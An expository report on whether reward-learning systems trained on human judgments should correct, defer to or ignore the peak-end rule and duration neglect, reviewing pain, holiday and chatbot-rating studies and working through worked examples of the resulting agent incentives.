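# Should reward learners correct peak-end effects in human labels or defer to them?

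## Judging an episode afterwards and learning a reward from the judgment

The peak-end rule is a psychological finding that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment, and that its length hardly matters. Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer from human judgments how good an agent's behaviour is, express this as a number, and train the agent to get a higher number. Many of these judgments come from people who watch or live through an episode and judge it at the end. If peaks and endings dominate those judgments, the system's designer has to decide whether that weighting is an error to remove before training the agent or part of what the person wants.

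In this report, a label is a human judgment used as training data, either a rating of one episode or a choice between two. The labeller is the person who gives it, whether or not they lived through the episode. A reward learner is a system that infers a numerical reward from labels so that an agent can train on it.

### Four values of one episode

*Living, and thinking about it* (Kahneman and Riis, 2005) describes a music lover who listens with pleasure to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch near the end that makes a shocking sound. People commonly say that such an ending ruined the whole experience. Kahneman and Riis reply that it ruined only the memory, since the listener had already enjoyed the half hour before it.

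Suppose the listener rates the experience every five minutes, using positive numbers for pleasant and negative numbers for unpleasant. The ratings for the first half hour might be 5, 6, 7, 6, 6 and 7, and the rating for the last stretch, with the scratch, might be −4. Each rating is a moment reward, which measures how good or bad one moment of an episode is. Economists call it instant utility or moment utility. Zero is the neutral point, where a moment is neither good nor bad. Without a neutral point, nobody could tell whether five more minutes would make an episode better or worse.

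Experienced utility is the total of what the listener felt, added up over time. Here it is 33. On an undamaged disc whose last stretch earned a 6, it would have been 43, so the scratch cost the listener a little under a quarter of the total. (The standard economic treatment, by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, calls this sum "total utility" and uses "experienced utility" as a wider heading. The narrower meaning is the one that matters below.)

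Remembered utility is the overall value the listener gives the episode when looking back on it. A listener who says that the scratch ruined everything reports a remembered utility far lower than one would expect from 33 out of 43.

Decision utility is the value that an observer infers from choices, such as whether the listener plays the disc again or how much he would pay to replace it. It can fail to reflect experience at all. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and his choices imply equal decision utilities for two very unequal experiences. People with normal memory choose better, but they too can learn only from what they remember, and Kahneman and colleagues conclude that choices about repeating an episode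 generally follow remembered utility. This matters for reward learning because a label that takes the form of a choice is primarily evidence of decision utility, and inferring what someone felt moment by moment from that label requires a further assumption.

### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

As a formula, the peak-end rule is

score = w × peak + (1 − w) × end

where "end" is the last moment reward, "peak" is the moment reward furthest from the neutral point in either direction, with its sign kept, and w is a number between 0 and 1. Kahneman and colleagues use a simple average, which is w = ½. Kahneman and Riis allow other weights, including the case in which the end alone counts (w = 0).

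With w = ½, the undamaged symphony scores (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5 and the scratched one (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5. The scratch reduces the experienced total by less than a quarter but the remembered score by more than three quarters. If the noise were bad enough to be rated −9, it would be both peak and end, and the remembered score would drop to −9 although the moment rewards still summed to 28. That −9 is tentative, because the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues reviewed used episodes that were pleasant throughout or unpleasant throughout. The treatment of mixed episodes is therefore more a convention than a finding.

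The formula does not include the episode's length. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) named this feature duration neglect and defined it as "little or no independent effect of duration" on later evaluations. Duration can still have an indirect effect. A long unpleasant film may get a worse rating than a short one if the viewer's discomfort grows as the film goes on, but then the growing discomfort explains the rating, and the film's length adds nothing further. People often know how long an episode lasted but don't use that knowledge when they evaluate it.

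Fredrickson and Kahneman contrast two views of memory. If memory worked like a film, a person could replay an episode and weight each part by its duration, which amounts to adding up the moments. If memory keeps a few snapshots, the natural operation is to average them, and an average can improve when something bad is added. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, in which subjects judged another person's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. Subjects reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort to the shorter one. If each rating is treated as a negative reward, the extra five minutes lower the sum from −15 to −19 but raise the peak-end score from −8 to −6.

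The same reversal also appears in choices about real pain. In the most famous example, subjects preferred to repeat the longer of two cold-water immersions. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found a large peak-end effect and almost no effect of duration.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reward learners receive judgments of whole episodes, or of short clips cut from them, and have to infer the reward at each moment from those judgments.

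Most later work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes a method for training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without writing down what counts as success. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. While the agent acted, people compared clips of its behaviour and a neural network adjusted its estimate of each step's reward to fit the comparisons so far. The agent trained to maximise the sum of these estimated rewards. In this setting nobody experiences the episode, since a simulated robot feels nothing, and the moment reward is how good the labeller considers a given moment of behaviour to be.

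To fit rewards to choices, the learner needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (score A − score B))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. With β = 1, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. The learner then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each label. A label to which the model gave 73% adds 0.31 to the loss, and the opposite label would have added 1.31.

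The factor β measures how reliably choices follow scores. At zero the labeller chooses at random, and at very high values they nearly always choose the clip with the higher score. Researchers often call β the rationality parameter, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it to deal with biased labels. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) But a low β describes the peak-end rule poorly. It brings the probabilities closer to one half, but the clip with the higher score remains the favourite as long as β is positive. The peak-end rule changes which clip is the favourite in the pair 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4, so modelling it requires changing the score.

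The learner almost always takes the score to be the partial return, the plain sum of the moment rewards over the clip. The learner's assumption about how moment rewards combine into a label is its label model, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) report in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most work uses this one. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, still describe it as the assumption behind most of the literature, and add that people's preferences also depend on how good the final step of a clip is, which a plain sum does not capture. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that their formula could be read as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen within a clip. A labeller who follows the peak-end rule is not indifferent to timing.

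Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, note that the standard model requires a labeller to assess each step independently and then add up the assessments accurately, with equal weight. They cite the peak-end rule as a reason to expect people watching behaviour on a screen to judge it differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that a model that describes people's choices poorly may lead to a poor approximation of the reward behind them.

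A separate difficulty is that comparing clips of equal length cannot establish the neutral point, where reward is zero. Adding 3 to every moment reward raises both clips' sums equally and leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The zero point therefore has to be set some other way, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their estimates to have a mean of zero. This does little harm when every episode lasts equally long. But if the agent can prolong an episode or cut it short, the position of zero determines which it will do.

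### The question, and three ways to respond

The clearest statement of the problem is in an appendix footnote in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022). The paper drops the assumption that a labeller scores each step independently. The reward at each step may also depend on a hidden state, a running memory of what has happened so far, which a recurrent neural network learns from the labels. The hidden state could be a fact about the environment that the agent cannot observe, such as whether it has already picked up a key, or something in the labeller's mind. One possible use the paper lists is learning from ratings that were biased after the event, even though the person's reward at each moment depended only on that moment. Its example is a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers'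 star ratings.

In the footnote, Early and colleagues then ask what an agent should do with a reward model that has captured such a bias. It could maximise reward with the bias included, which might lead it to favour its peak and its final moment over uniformly good performance, or it could maximise reward without the bias and treat all moments alike. They connect the choice to the distinction between experienced and remembered utility, and to that between first-order and second-order preferences, meaning what people want and what they would want themselves to want. They leave the answer to people with more relevant expertise, but insist that the reward model has to include the bias whichever answer is right. Their experiments provide no evidence about the choice, since the labels came from programmed reward functions and none of the five tasks involved a peak-end labeller.

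The footnote offers two options, correcting the peak-end effect or deferring to it, but common practice is to ignore it. Designers who ignore the effect fit a plain sum of moment rewards to the labels, although people did not produce the labels by summing, and have the agent maximise that sum. Those who correct it model the peak-end weighting, use the model to recover the moment rewards, and have the agent maximise their sum. Those who defer to it model the weighting in the same way but have the agent maximise the remembered score. "Correct" here refers to the procedure and does not imply that the weighting is a mistake.

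Ignoring peak-end effects differs from deferring to them, even though both take the labels at face value. Suppose a labeller prefers an episode with discomfort ratings of −2, −5, −8, −4 to one with ratings of −2, −5, −8, and the learner assumes that the labeller judges episodes by a plain sum of rewards. The two sums share their first three terms, so the longer episode can have the higher sum only if the fourth moment has a positive reward. The learner therefore assigns a positive reward to a moderately unpleasant moment. An agent that maximises the fitted sum will then prolong the episode for as long as it can, because every further moment of the same kind adds reward.

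A deferring agent has no such incentive. Adding one moment at −4 raises the remembered score from −8 to −6, but adding a second changes neither the peak nor the end, so the score stays the same. A correcting agent, if its label model is right, recovers the moment's true value of −4 and doesn't add it at all. Ignoring the effect therefore leads to behaviour that serves neither standard, because the tenth unpleasant moment makes the episode worse to live through without improving the memory of it. A real learner fits thousands of comparisons at once and will settle on some compromise between them, so the distortion may be less severe, but the learner is still fitting a sum that the labeller never computed.

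The three responses coincide when an episode consists of a single moment, because its peak, end and sum are then the same number. Most training of language models on human preferences comes close to this case because it treats a whole reply as one step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this effectively removes the differences between label models. The differences return when the labeller judges something with many steps, such as a robot's run or a multi-turn conversation.

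## How closely human judgments follow peaks and endings

The harm from ignoring the peak-end rule depends on how closely labellers follow it. Most measurements come from studies of pain, because people can report pain while they feel it and nearly everyone wants less of it. Researchers can then compare those reports with what the same person says or chooses afterwards.

### The cold-water experiment

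Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, gave 32 male students two painful trials. In the short one, a student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long one, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students still found painful, but less so. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one, even though repeating the short one would have meant less pain.

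With 32 people, a 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about 51% to 82%. The researchers also worried that reporting discomfort during a trial might draw attention to its worst and last moments, so they repeated the experiment without live reports. This time 24 of 37 participants (65%) chose the long trial. That result alone is compatible with an even split, but the two samples together give 46 out of 69, or two thirds, with an interval of roughly 55% to 77%. It is therefore fairly secure that a majority preferred the longer trial and that a sizeable minority chose the shorter one. The minority matters for a reward learner that fits one label model to everybody.

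The students' choices depended on how much relief they felt. During the trials they turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. The average reading after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra half minute. Of the 21 students whose reading fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split five to six. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because without relief the two trials have nearly the same peak and end.

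Afterwards the students compared the two trials on several scales. On average they knew which one had lasted longer. They also said the longer trial had caused less overall discomfort, which is false if "overall" means the total, since it contained everything in the short trial and more. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with their comparisons of discomfort and at only 0.16 with those of duration.

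The experiment provides little evidence about peaks, however, because the worst moment was about equally bad in both trials. The choices show that the ending mattered a lot and the length very little, but a student who considered only the last moment would have chosen the same way as one who averaged the peak and the end.

### Colonoscopy patients

Studies in which the worst moment varies from person to person give better evidence about the peak. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, followed 154 patients through a colonoscopy and 133 through lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up kidney stones. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged their total pain. These judgments correlated strongly with the peak pain and with the pain of the last three minutes (P < 0.005 for each). The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to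 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the longer ones as noticeably worse, either straight afterwards or a month later.

Such correlations cannot show that the ending itself changed the memory, because a patient with a painful ending may have had a painful procedure throughout. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the effect of the ending in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For 345 patients, the doctors proceeded as usual. For the other 337, they left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which prolonged the procedure but made its last minutes milder. Nobody told the patients which group they were in. On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the final three minutes averaged 1.7 in the group with the milder ending and 2.5 in the other. The peaks were almost the same, at 8.0 and 8.1.

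The milder ending slightly improved patients' memory of the colonoscopy. Patients marked their total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line, and the average mark was 4.4 with the milder ending and 4.9 without it (P = 0.006), a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Patients also ranked the colonoscopy among other unpleasant events, such as two days in bed with the flu, and 8% of those who had the milder ending ranked it last, compared with 14% of those who did not.

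The peak-end formula predicts a difference close to the one observed. With equal weights on peak and end, the two groups' averages give scores of 4.85 and 5.3, a difference of 0.45, and their remembered pain differed by 0.5. Average pain over the whole procedure was 3.5 and 3.7, which would predict a difference of only 0.2. These results favour the peak-end rule only weakly, because the 95% interval around the observed difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which includes both predictions, and because a point on the pain scale need not equal a centimetre on the line.

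The effect on behaviour was less certain. Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 53% of patients with the milder ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (P > 0.20), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points. After they adjusted for predictors of return (an earlier colonoscopy, the reason for this one, and abnormal findings), the odds of returning were 41% higher with the milder ending (confidence interval 2% to 96%, P = 0.038).

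Adjusting was reasonable because, by chance, the patients who had the usual procedure were already more likely to return. Of these patients, 47% had had a colonoscopy before, compared with 41% of the other group, and more of them had abnormal findings. But the researchers chose the three predictors by a stepwise search through the trial's own data, which makes a p-value just below 0.05 less convincing. Most of the effect came from patients with at most one predictor, of whom 43% returned after the milder ending and 32% after the usual one. Among patients with two or three predictors, the rates were 72% and 71%. Whether a doctor may lengthen a procedure for this benefit is a question of consent, discussed in a later section.

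Redelmeier and colleagues also measured how well different features of the recorded pain predicted the memory of it, across both groups:

| Feature of the recorded pain | Correlation with rated discomfort | Correlation with rank among unpleasant events |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the procedure | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Peak | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Middle three minutes | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Final three minutes | 0.33 | 0.22 |
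| First three minutes | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Duration | 0.10 | 0.09 |

These figures clearly show duration neglect, but they don't clearly show that peaks and endings have a special status. Average pain predicted patients' later ratings better than peak pain did, and pain in the final minutes predicted them barely better than pain in the first minutes. These comparisons don't fully test the peak-end rule, which combines peak and final pain and may predict better than either does alone.

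### Peak and end, or just the average?

The same ambiguity appears in pooled studies. In the meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, the correlation between the peak-end score and later evaluations was 0.581 (95% interval 0.487 to 0.661), so the peak-end score accounts for about a third of the variation in evaluations. Peak and end predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did, but the overall average predicted them about as well.

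Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008), in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, accept that the peak-end rule often predicts evaluations better than an average does, but show that the two are hard to separate because they can rank experiences in much the same order. This can happen when there is persistence, meaning that each impression resembles the one before. If pain changes slowly, the last minute is a fair sample of the minutes before it. It can also happen when people perceive the same stimulus differently. Someone who finds everything about a procedure more painful than other patients do will report a higher peak, end and average, so the three rise and fall together across patients. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin estimate both conditions from earlier studies and find a high association between peak-end scores and averages in real data.

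For a reward learner, the difference between an average and a sum may matter more than the difference between an average and a peak-end score. When two clips are equally long, the one with the higher average also has the higher sum, so a labeller who averages will choose exactly as the standard label model assumes, up to a change of scale. When lengths differ, averaging can err in the same direction as the peak-end rule. The discomfort series 2-5-8 has an average of 5, and 2-5-8-4 has an average of 4.75, so a labeller who averages also prefers the series with more total discomfort, though by a much smaller margin than one who follows the peak-end rule. Evidence that averages predict judgments well therefore supports using a plain sum for clips of equal length, but counts against it when lengths vary.

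The agreement between averages and peak-end scores also depends on the episodes that people happened to have. Training pushes an agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may produce episodes with one very good moment and a good ending that are unlike any experienced by the patients and film viewers in these studies. A label model that was nearly right for ordinary episodes could be badly wrong for those.

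### Longer and more varied episodes

The peak-end rule is less accurate for episodes that are longer or more mixed than a colonoscopy, which has a clear beginning and end and is unpleasant throughout. *A Test of the Peak-End Rule with Extended Autobiographical Events* (Kemp, Burt and Furneaux, 2008) compared people's happiness during a holiday with the happiness they remembered afterwards. The rule predicted remembered happiness approximately, but happiness during the most memorable or most unusual 24 hours predicted it better. The length of the holiday again made almost no difference. In *Evaluating Multiepisode Events* (Miron-Shatz, 2009), people's evaluations of whole days did not appear to follow the rule.

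The best predictor was the most memorable day, which makes the rule hard to write into a label model. A program can find the most intense moment in a series of numbers, but it can't identify the most memorable day from them, because that day may have been unusual without being especially happy or unhappy.

Scharbert, Back and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of well-being in everyday life and described the evidence as mixed. Some studies found effects of both peaks and ends, others found only one of them, and others found neither once they controlled for the average of all the momentary reports. In Scharbert and colleagues' own data, the effects depended on whether the question asked for a global judgment or a more specific one, and on whether the researchers defined a peak or an end as a single momentary state, a day or a week. A designer who fits a peak-end label model must also decide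 how long a moment lasts, because the rule doesn't specify it. In a robot's run, the "end" could be the last frame or the last ten seconds.

Duration neglect may also depend on the material. Li and Lapate (2022) showed people sequences that mixed pleasant and unpleasant material in changing order, and found a peak-end effect without duration neglect. Their work is a conference poster and therefore limited evidence, but it suggests that a label model could need a term for duration even where peaks and endings matter.

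The psychologists who established the rule described exceptions to it. In the cold-water paper, Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipated. They cite evidence that how fast things improve or worsen affects evaluations, and they suspect that first moments sometimes dominate. They also mention cases in which the peak doesn't count. For example, someone who spends an episode hoping for a good result and is then disappointed may give the pleasure of hoping no weight when looking back. Redelmeier and colleagues add that duration has more influence when it is highly salient, as in a wait for surgery, or when it goes along with intensity, as in labour.

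When remembered and experienced enjoyment differ, choices seem to follow the memory. Kahneman and Riis report a study of holidays by Wirtz and colleagues (2003), in which people's recollections differed substantially from the enjoyment they had reported during the trip. Recalled enjoyment, but not experienced enjoyment, predicted whether they wanted to repeat the holiday. So a label like "I would do that again" probably contains any distortion in the memory, even where the peak-end formula describes that distortion poorly.

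### Judging somebody else's episode

The judgments described so far came from people who had lived through the episodes. Many labellers instead watch a recording of a robot or read somebody else's conversation. They have no memory of pain or pleasure to distort, so one might expect them to come closer to adding up the moments.

The available evidence suggests that, at least when judging discomfort, people rely on the peak and the end rather than the total. In Varey and Kahneman's experiment with the series 2-5-8-4, an equally weighted combination of peak and end accounted for 94% of the variance in subjects' evaluations of another person's discomfort. Adding duration raised this by only three percentage points. The 94% is far higher than any figure in the studies of patients, no doubt partly because the subjects had only a few numbers to go on. Even so, the subjects did not add up the numbers,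 although a short list is about the easiest case for doing so.

The attending physician and nurse in Redelmeier and Kahneman's colonoscopy study each judged the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings. The worst and final moments dominated their judgments, as they had the patients', and the length of the procedure had no effect. Replacing the person who had the experience with a trained observer therefore does not, by itself, remove this weighting from the labels used in reward learning.

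The way an episode is presented can affect whether observers neglect its duration. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) reports that people neglected duration when they judged an episode from numbers, and that graphs eliminated the neglect. A graph shows duration as a visible length, whereas readers have to work it out from a list of numbers. Duration neglect in observers therefore seems to depend more on what the display makes easy to see than on a fixed preference for short summaries. A video is neither a list nor a graph, so it isn't obvious which result applies to it.

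Watching an event and living through it are also not always separate. In the film study by Fredrickson and Kahneman, subjects watched short, plotless clips, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation, and rated their feelings as they watched. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted the overall judgment well, and the film's length had no independent effect. The viewers only observed the amputation, but they felt the disgust themselves. A labeller who watches a robot nearly drop a glass is in a similar position, and the label may reflect the moment of alarm as much as the labeller's assessment of the robot.

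Most labelling differs from these studies in what people judge. The observers judged how bad something felt, either for themselves or for somebody else. A labeller usually judges how well an agent behaved, and may have instructions about what counts as good behaviour. The clips can also be far shorter. The cold-water trials lasted 60 and 90 seconds and the shortest colonoscopy four minutes, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips of one or two seconds, which contain little that a labeller could forget.

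### Ratings of conversations

Conversations with chatbots are closer to the case that matters here, because they have many steps and people often rate them once, at the end. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, asked paid workers to chat with one of four chatbots for six messages on each side. After every reply, the worker marked whether the reply was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, the worker rated the bot on the same three qualities from 1 to 5. Each evaluation had 68 final ratings on average. Smith and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how strongly each turn's rating was associated with the final score, with the ratings of the other turns held constant.

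Later turns generally had larger coefficients, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the workers may have a recency bias, a tendency to give the latest information more weight. According to psychological research the paper cites, this bias is strongest when people judge immediately. The workers gave their final ratings right after taking part in the conversations, so the pattern might have been weaker if they had waited a day.

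Bias may not be the reason early turns count for less in final scores, because even a worker with a perfect memory would give them less weight if they revealed little about how good a chatbot is. Every conversation opened with the worker typing "Hi!", and the first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries. When workers chose between two bots turn by turn, the results tended to be closer to even in the first turn or two, and Smith and colleagues suggest that greetings may be harder to judge.

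Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, obtained a similar result from people rating conversations they had not taken part in. They took 40 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and had 32 workers assess them as if the recommender were an automated system. Five workers read each conversation, rated three selected replies, and then gave an overall rating from 1 to 5. When the other person accepted a film suggested in the final turn, that success affected the overall impression more than the earlier turns did, though Siro and colleagues do not quantify the difference. Of the comments workers wrote to explain their ratings, 10.8% mentioned success in the last interaction, such as a system that "finally recommends a good movie at the very end".

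Giving extra weight to the ending is easy to defend here. The conversation was meant to find a film, and the last turn often showed whether that had happened. A worker who gives that turn extra weight may be rating the outcome, and may be right to do so. In the cold-water experiment, by contrast, the final half minute only improved how participants remembered the experience.

The workers judged slightly more than half of the conversations inefficient, meaning that no suitable suggestion came within the first three exchanges, but they still rated 64% of those satisfactory overall. Siro and colleagues found that whether the recommender completed the task explained 69% of the variation in overall ratings when considered alone, and efficiency explained 33%. This only loosely resembles duration neglect, because efficiency mattered to the workers, though less than getting a film in the end.

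Neither study tested for an effect of the peak. Smith and colleagues' data could hardly have shown one, because workers could mark a reply as interesting but not as by far the best or worst moment of the conversation. Their result fits a peak-end rule and a simple recency effect equally well, but the two require different label models. Under recency, a moment's weight depends on its position, so a learner could still add up the moments, giving later ones larger weights. Under the peak-end rule, the weight also depends on how intense the moment is compared with the others, which no fixed set of weights can reproduce.

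A pair of episodes can distinguish a recency effect from the peak-end rule. Suppose the first has moment rewards of 8, 2, 5 and 5, and the second has 5 throughout. Both sum to 20 and end on 5, so a labeller who adds up the moments is indifferent. A labeller with a recency effect, who weights the moments 1, 2, 3 and 4, scores the episodes at 47 and 50 and prefers the second. A labeller who follows the peak-end rule with equal weights scores them at 6.5 and 5 and prefers the first. If a designer treats a recency effect as evidence of the full peak-end rule, the learner will wrongly predict that the labeller with the recency effect prefers the first episode.

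## What the learner recovers if it ignores, corrects or defers

The cold-water experiment is simple enough to work through by hand for all three learners. Both trials began with a minute in painfully cold water. The long trial then added half a minute in slightly warmer water, and 69% of the students chose to repeat the long trial.

### The cold-water choice

A learner that ignores the peak-end rule assumes that the students compared two sums of moment rewards. The first 60 seconds were the same in both trials, so they add the same amount to both sums and cancel out. Only the total reward of the extra 30 seconds is left to explain the choice. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

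logistic(total reward of the extra 30 seconds) = 0.69

so the total is ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80, or about +0.027 a second. In the learned reward, painful water is mildly good.

A different β would rescale this number without changing its sign. The small sample is also unlikely to have changed the sign, since the 95% interval around the 69% ran from about 51% to 82%, and those shares would give totals of 0.04 and 1.5, both positive. In the cold-water paper, Kahneman and colleagues call the rule that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse "temporal monotonicity". Most of the students' choices break this rule, which no sum of negative rewards can do.

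An agent that maximises this reward keeps the hand in the water for as long as it can, since every ten minutes earn another 16 points. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the same behaviour in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), using a simple grid world where an agent loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal. If the −1 becomes +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal. In their experiments with episodes of varying length, the plain-sum model performed catastrophically badly until they added a stopgap, whether the preferences came from a program or from people. The missing neutral point caused this, not the peak-end rule, but an agent whose reward has the wrong sign behaves the same way whatever the cause.

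More data does not necessarily help. Suppose people also compare a minute in the cold water with a minute holding a dry towel, and 99% choose the towel. If the towel has a reward of zero, the cold minute gets a total reward of −4.6. A learner whose reward function distinguishes the two water temperatures can fit both results perfectly by giving the colder water a negative reward and the slightly warmer water a positive one. Its agent would put a dry hand into the cold water for a minute if it could then keep the hand in the warmer water for at least three minutes.

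A cruder learner, which has to give all painful water the same reward, fits the labels less well but produces better behaviour. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the reward that best fits them together is about −0.024 per second. This has the right sign, although the learner now predicts that only a third of people will choose the long trial.

Offering the towel would also test the ignoring learner's conclusion. That learner's reward implies that 69% of people, after a minute in the cold water, would rather stay in for the extra half minute than take a towel. Kahneman and colleagues did not expect even the students who chose the long trial to stay in. They didn't run this test, but they were probably right.

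A correcting learner explains the same choice without any pleasant moments. Suppose the moment reward is −8 throughout the first minute, then averages −7 over the extra half minute and ends at −6. These round numbers are close to the students' dial readings, with the sign reversed. With w = ½, the short trial has a remembered score of −8 and the long trial has one of (−8 − 6)/2 = −7. This one-point lead gives the long trial a 73% chance of being chosen, close to the observed 69%. The moment rewards add up to 60 × (−8) = −480 for the short trial and −480 + 30 × (−7) = −690 for the long one, so the correcting agent picks the short trial.

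The learner could not have inferred these numbers from the choice alone. With w = ½ and β = 1, a 69% majority implies only that the long trial ended 1.6 points better than the short one. The −8 came from the dial, so a learner without a dial needs another source for it. The agent's decision is less sensitive than the estimates, because it picks the short trial for any w as long as the extra moments are worse than neutral.

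A deferring agent starts from the same moment rewards but picks the long trial, because it has the higher remembered score. Spending more time at −6 doesn't change that score, since the peak and the end stay the same. The table compares the three learners. It gives the ignoring learner's totals relative to the short trial, because the minute that both trials share cancels out.

| What the agent maximises | Short trial | Long trial | Long trial plus ten minutes at −6 |
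|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore: fitted sum | 0 | +0.80 | +16.8 |
| Correct: sum of recovered moment rewards | −480 | −690 | −4,290 |
| Defer: remembered score | −8 | −7 | −7 |

The tie in the bottom row is safer than the ignoring agent's +16.8, but it can still cause harm. A deferring agent has no reason to take the hand out after 90 seconds, so any small incentive from elsewhere in its training could determine whether it stops at 90 seconds or ten minutes. A real person would probably not be indifferent between the two. Kahneman and colleagues expected duration to matter when an episode is much longer than people anticipate, and an agent that maximises the formula can easily reach lengths at which the formula no longer describes anyone's memory.

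The deferring agent's choice also depends on where the episode ends. If the episode includes drying the hand on a towel, and that moment is neutral, both trials have a peak of −8 and an end of 0, so both score −4 and the long trial loses its advantage. The students evidently didn't judge the trials this way, but a designer who defers has to decide where every episode ends, and moving that point by a few seconds can change what the agent does.

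### A holiday on a fixed budget

The difference between correcting and deferring grows when the agent can plan a whole episode. For example, a holiday planner might have 10 units of money to spread over 5 days. Spending x units on a day gives a moment reward of √x, so each further unit adds less than the one before. The traveller rates the holiday afterwards by the peak-end rule with w = ½.

| Spending on days 1 to 5 | Sum of moment rewards | Remembered score |
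|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 7.07 | 1.41 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 6.45 | 2.45 |

The correcting agent spends the same amount every day, because moving a unit from a day with less spending to one with more loses more value than it gains. The deferring agent spends everything on the last day. No day can be worth more than √10 = 3.16, and this plan gives both the peak and the end that value, so no other plan can score higher, whatever the value of w. The traveller has four empty days and one excellent one, and scores the holiday more than twice as high as five pleasant days.

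By each agent's own measure, its plan scores √5 (about 2.24) times as high as the other's (7.07/3.16 and 3.16/1.41). For a holiday of n days with 2 units per day, the factor is √n, which is 1 for a single day and about 4.5 for 20 days. The choice between correcting and deferring therefore matters more as episodes get longer.

The result also depends on diminishing returns. If a day were worth x instead of √x, every plan would have a sum of 10, so the correcting agent would rate the deferring agent's plan as highly as its own. Even with the square root, the last plan in the table achieves 91% of the best possible sum and 77% of the best possible remembered score. Neither agent would choose it, because each maximises only one of these measures, but a designer who is unsure which measure matters might prefer it.

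An ignoring agent can do badly on both the sum and the remembered score. Spending all the money on one day, whichever day it is, gives a remembered score of at least 1.58, compared with 1.41 for equal spending, so the traveller tends to prefer it. A learner that fits a plain sum to these comparisons will overvalue lavish days. But if its reward depends only on how much is spent each day, the order of the days doesn't affect the sum, and the agent has no reason to save the lavish day for last. It may well choose the third plan, whose sum is less than half the correcting agent's and whose remembered score is half the deferring agent's. If the reward could also depend on which day it is, the learner could give the last day extra weight, and its agent would behave more like a deferring one.

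### Keeping track of the peak

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can disregard the rewards it has already received, because they add the same amount to the total whatever it does next. An agent maximizing a remembered score has to take past rewards into account, because their effect on the score can depend on what it does next.

Suppose that the last event of the holiday is a dinner, and that the planner can book a restaurant that is reliably worth 7, or a new one that is equally likely to be worth 12 or 0. An agent that maximises the sum books the reliable restaurant, because 7 is more than the new one's average of 6. For a deferring agent with w = ½, the better choice depends on the best moment so far (assuming that nothing bad has happened):

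| Best moment so far | Score with the reliable restaurant | Average score with the new restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 9 |

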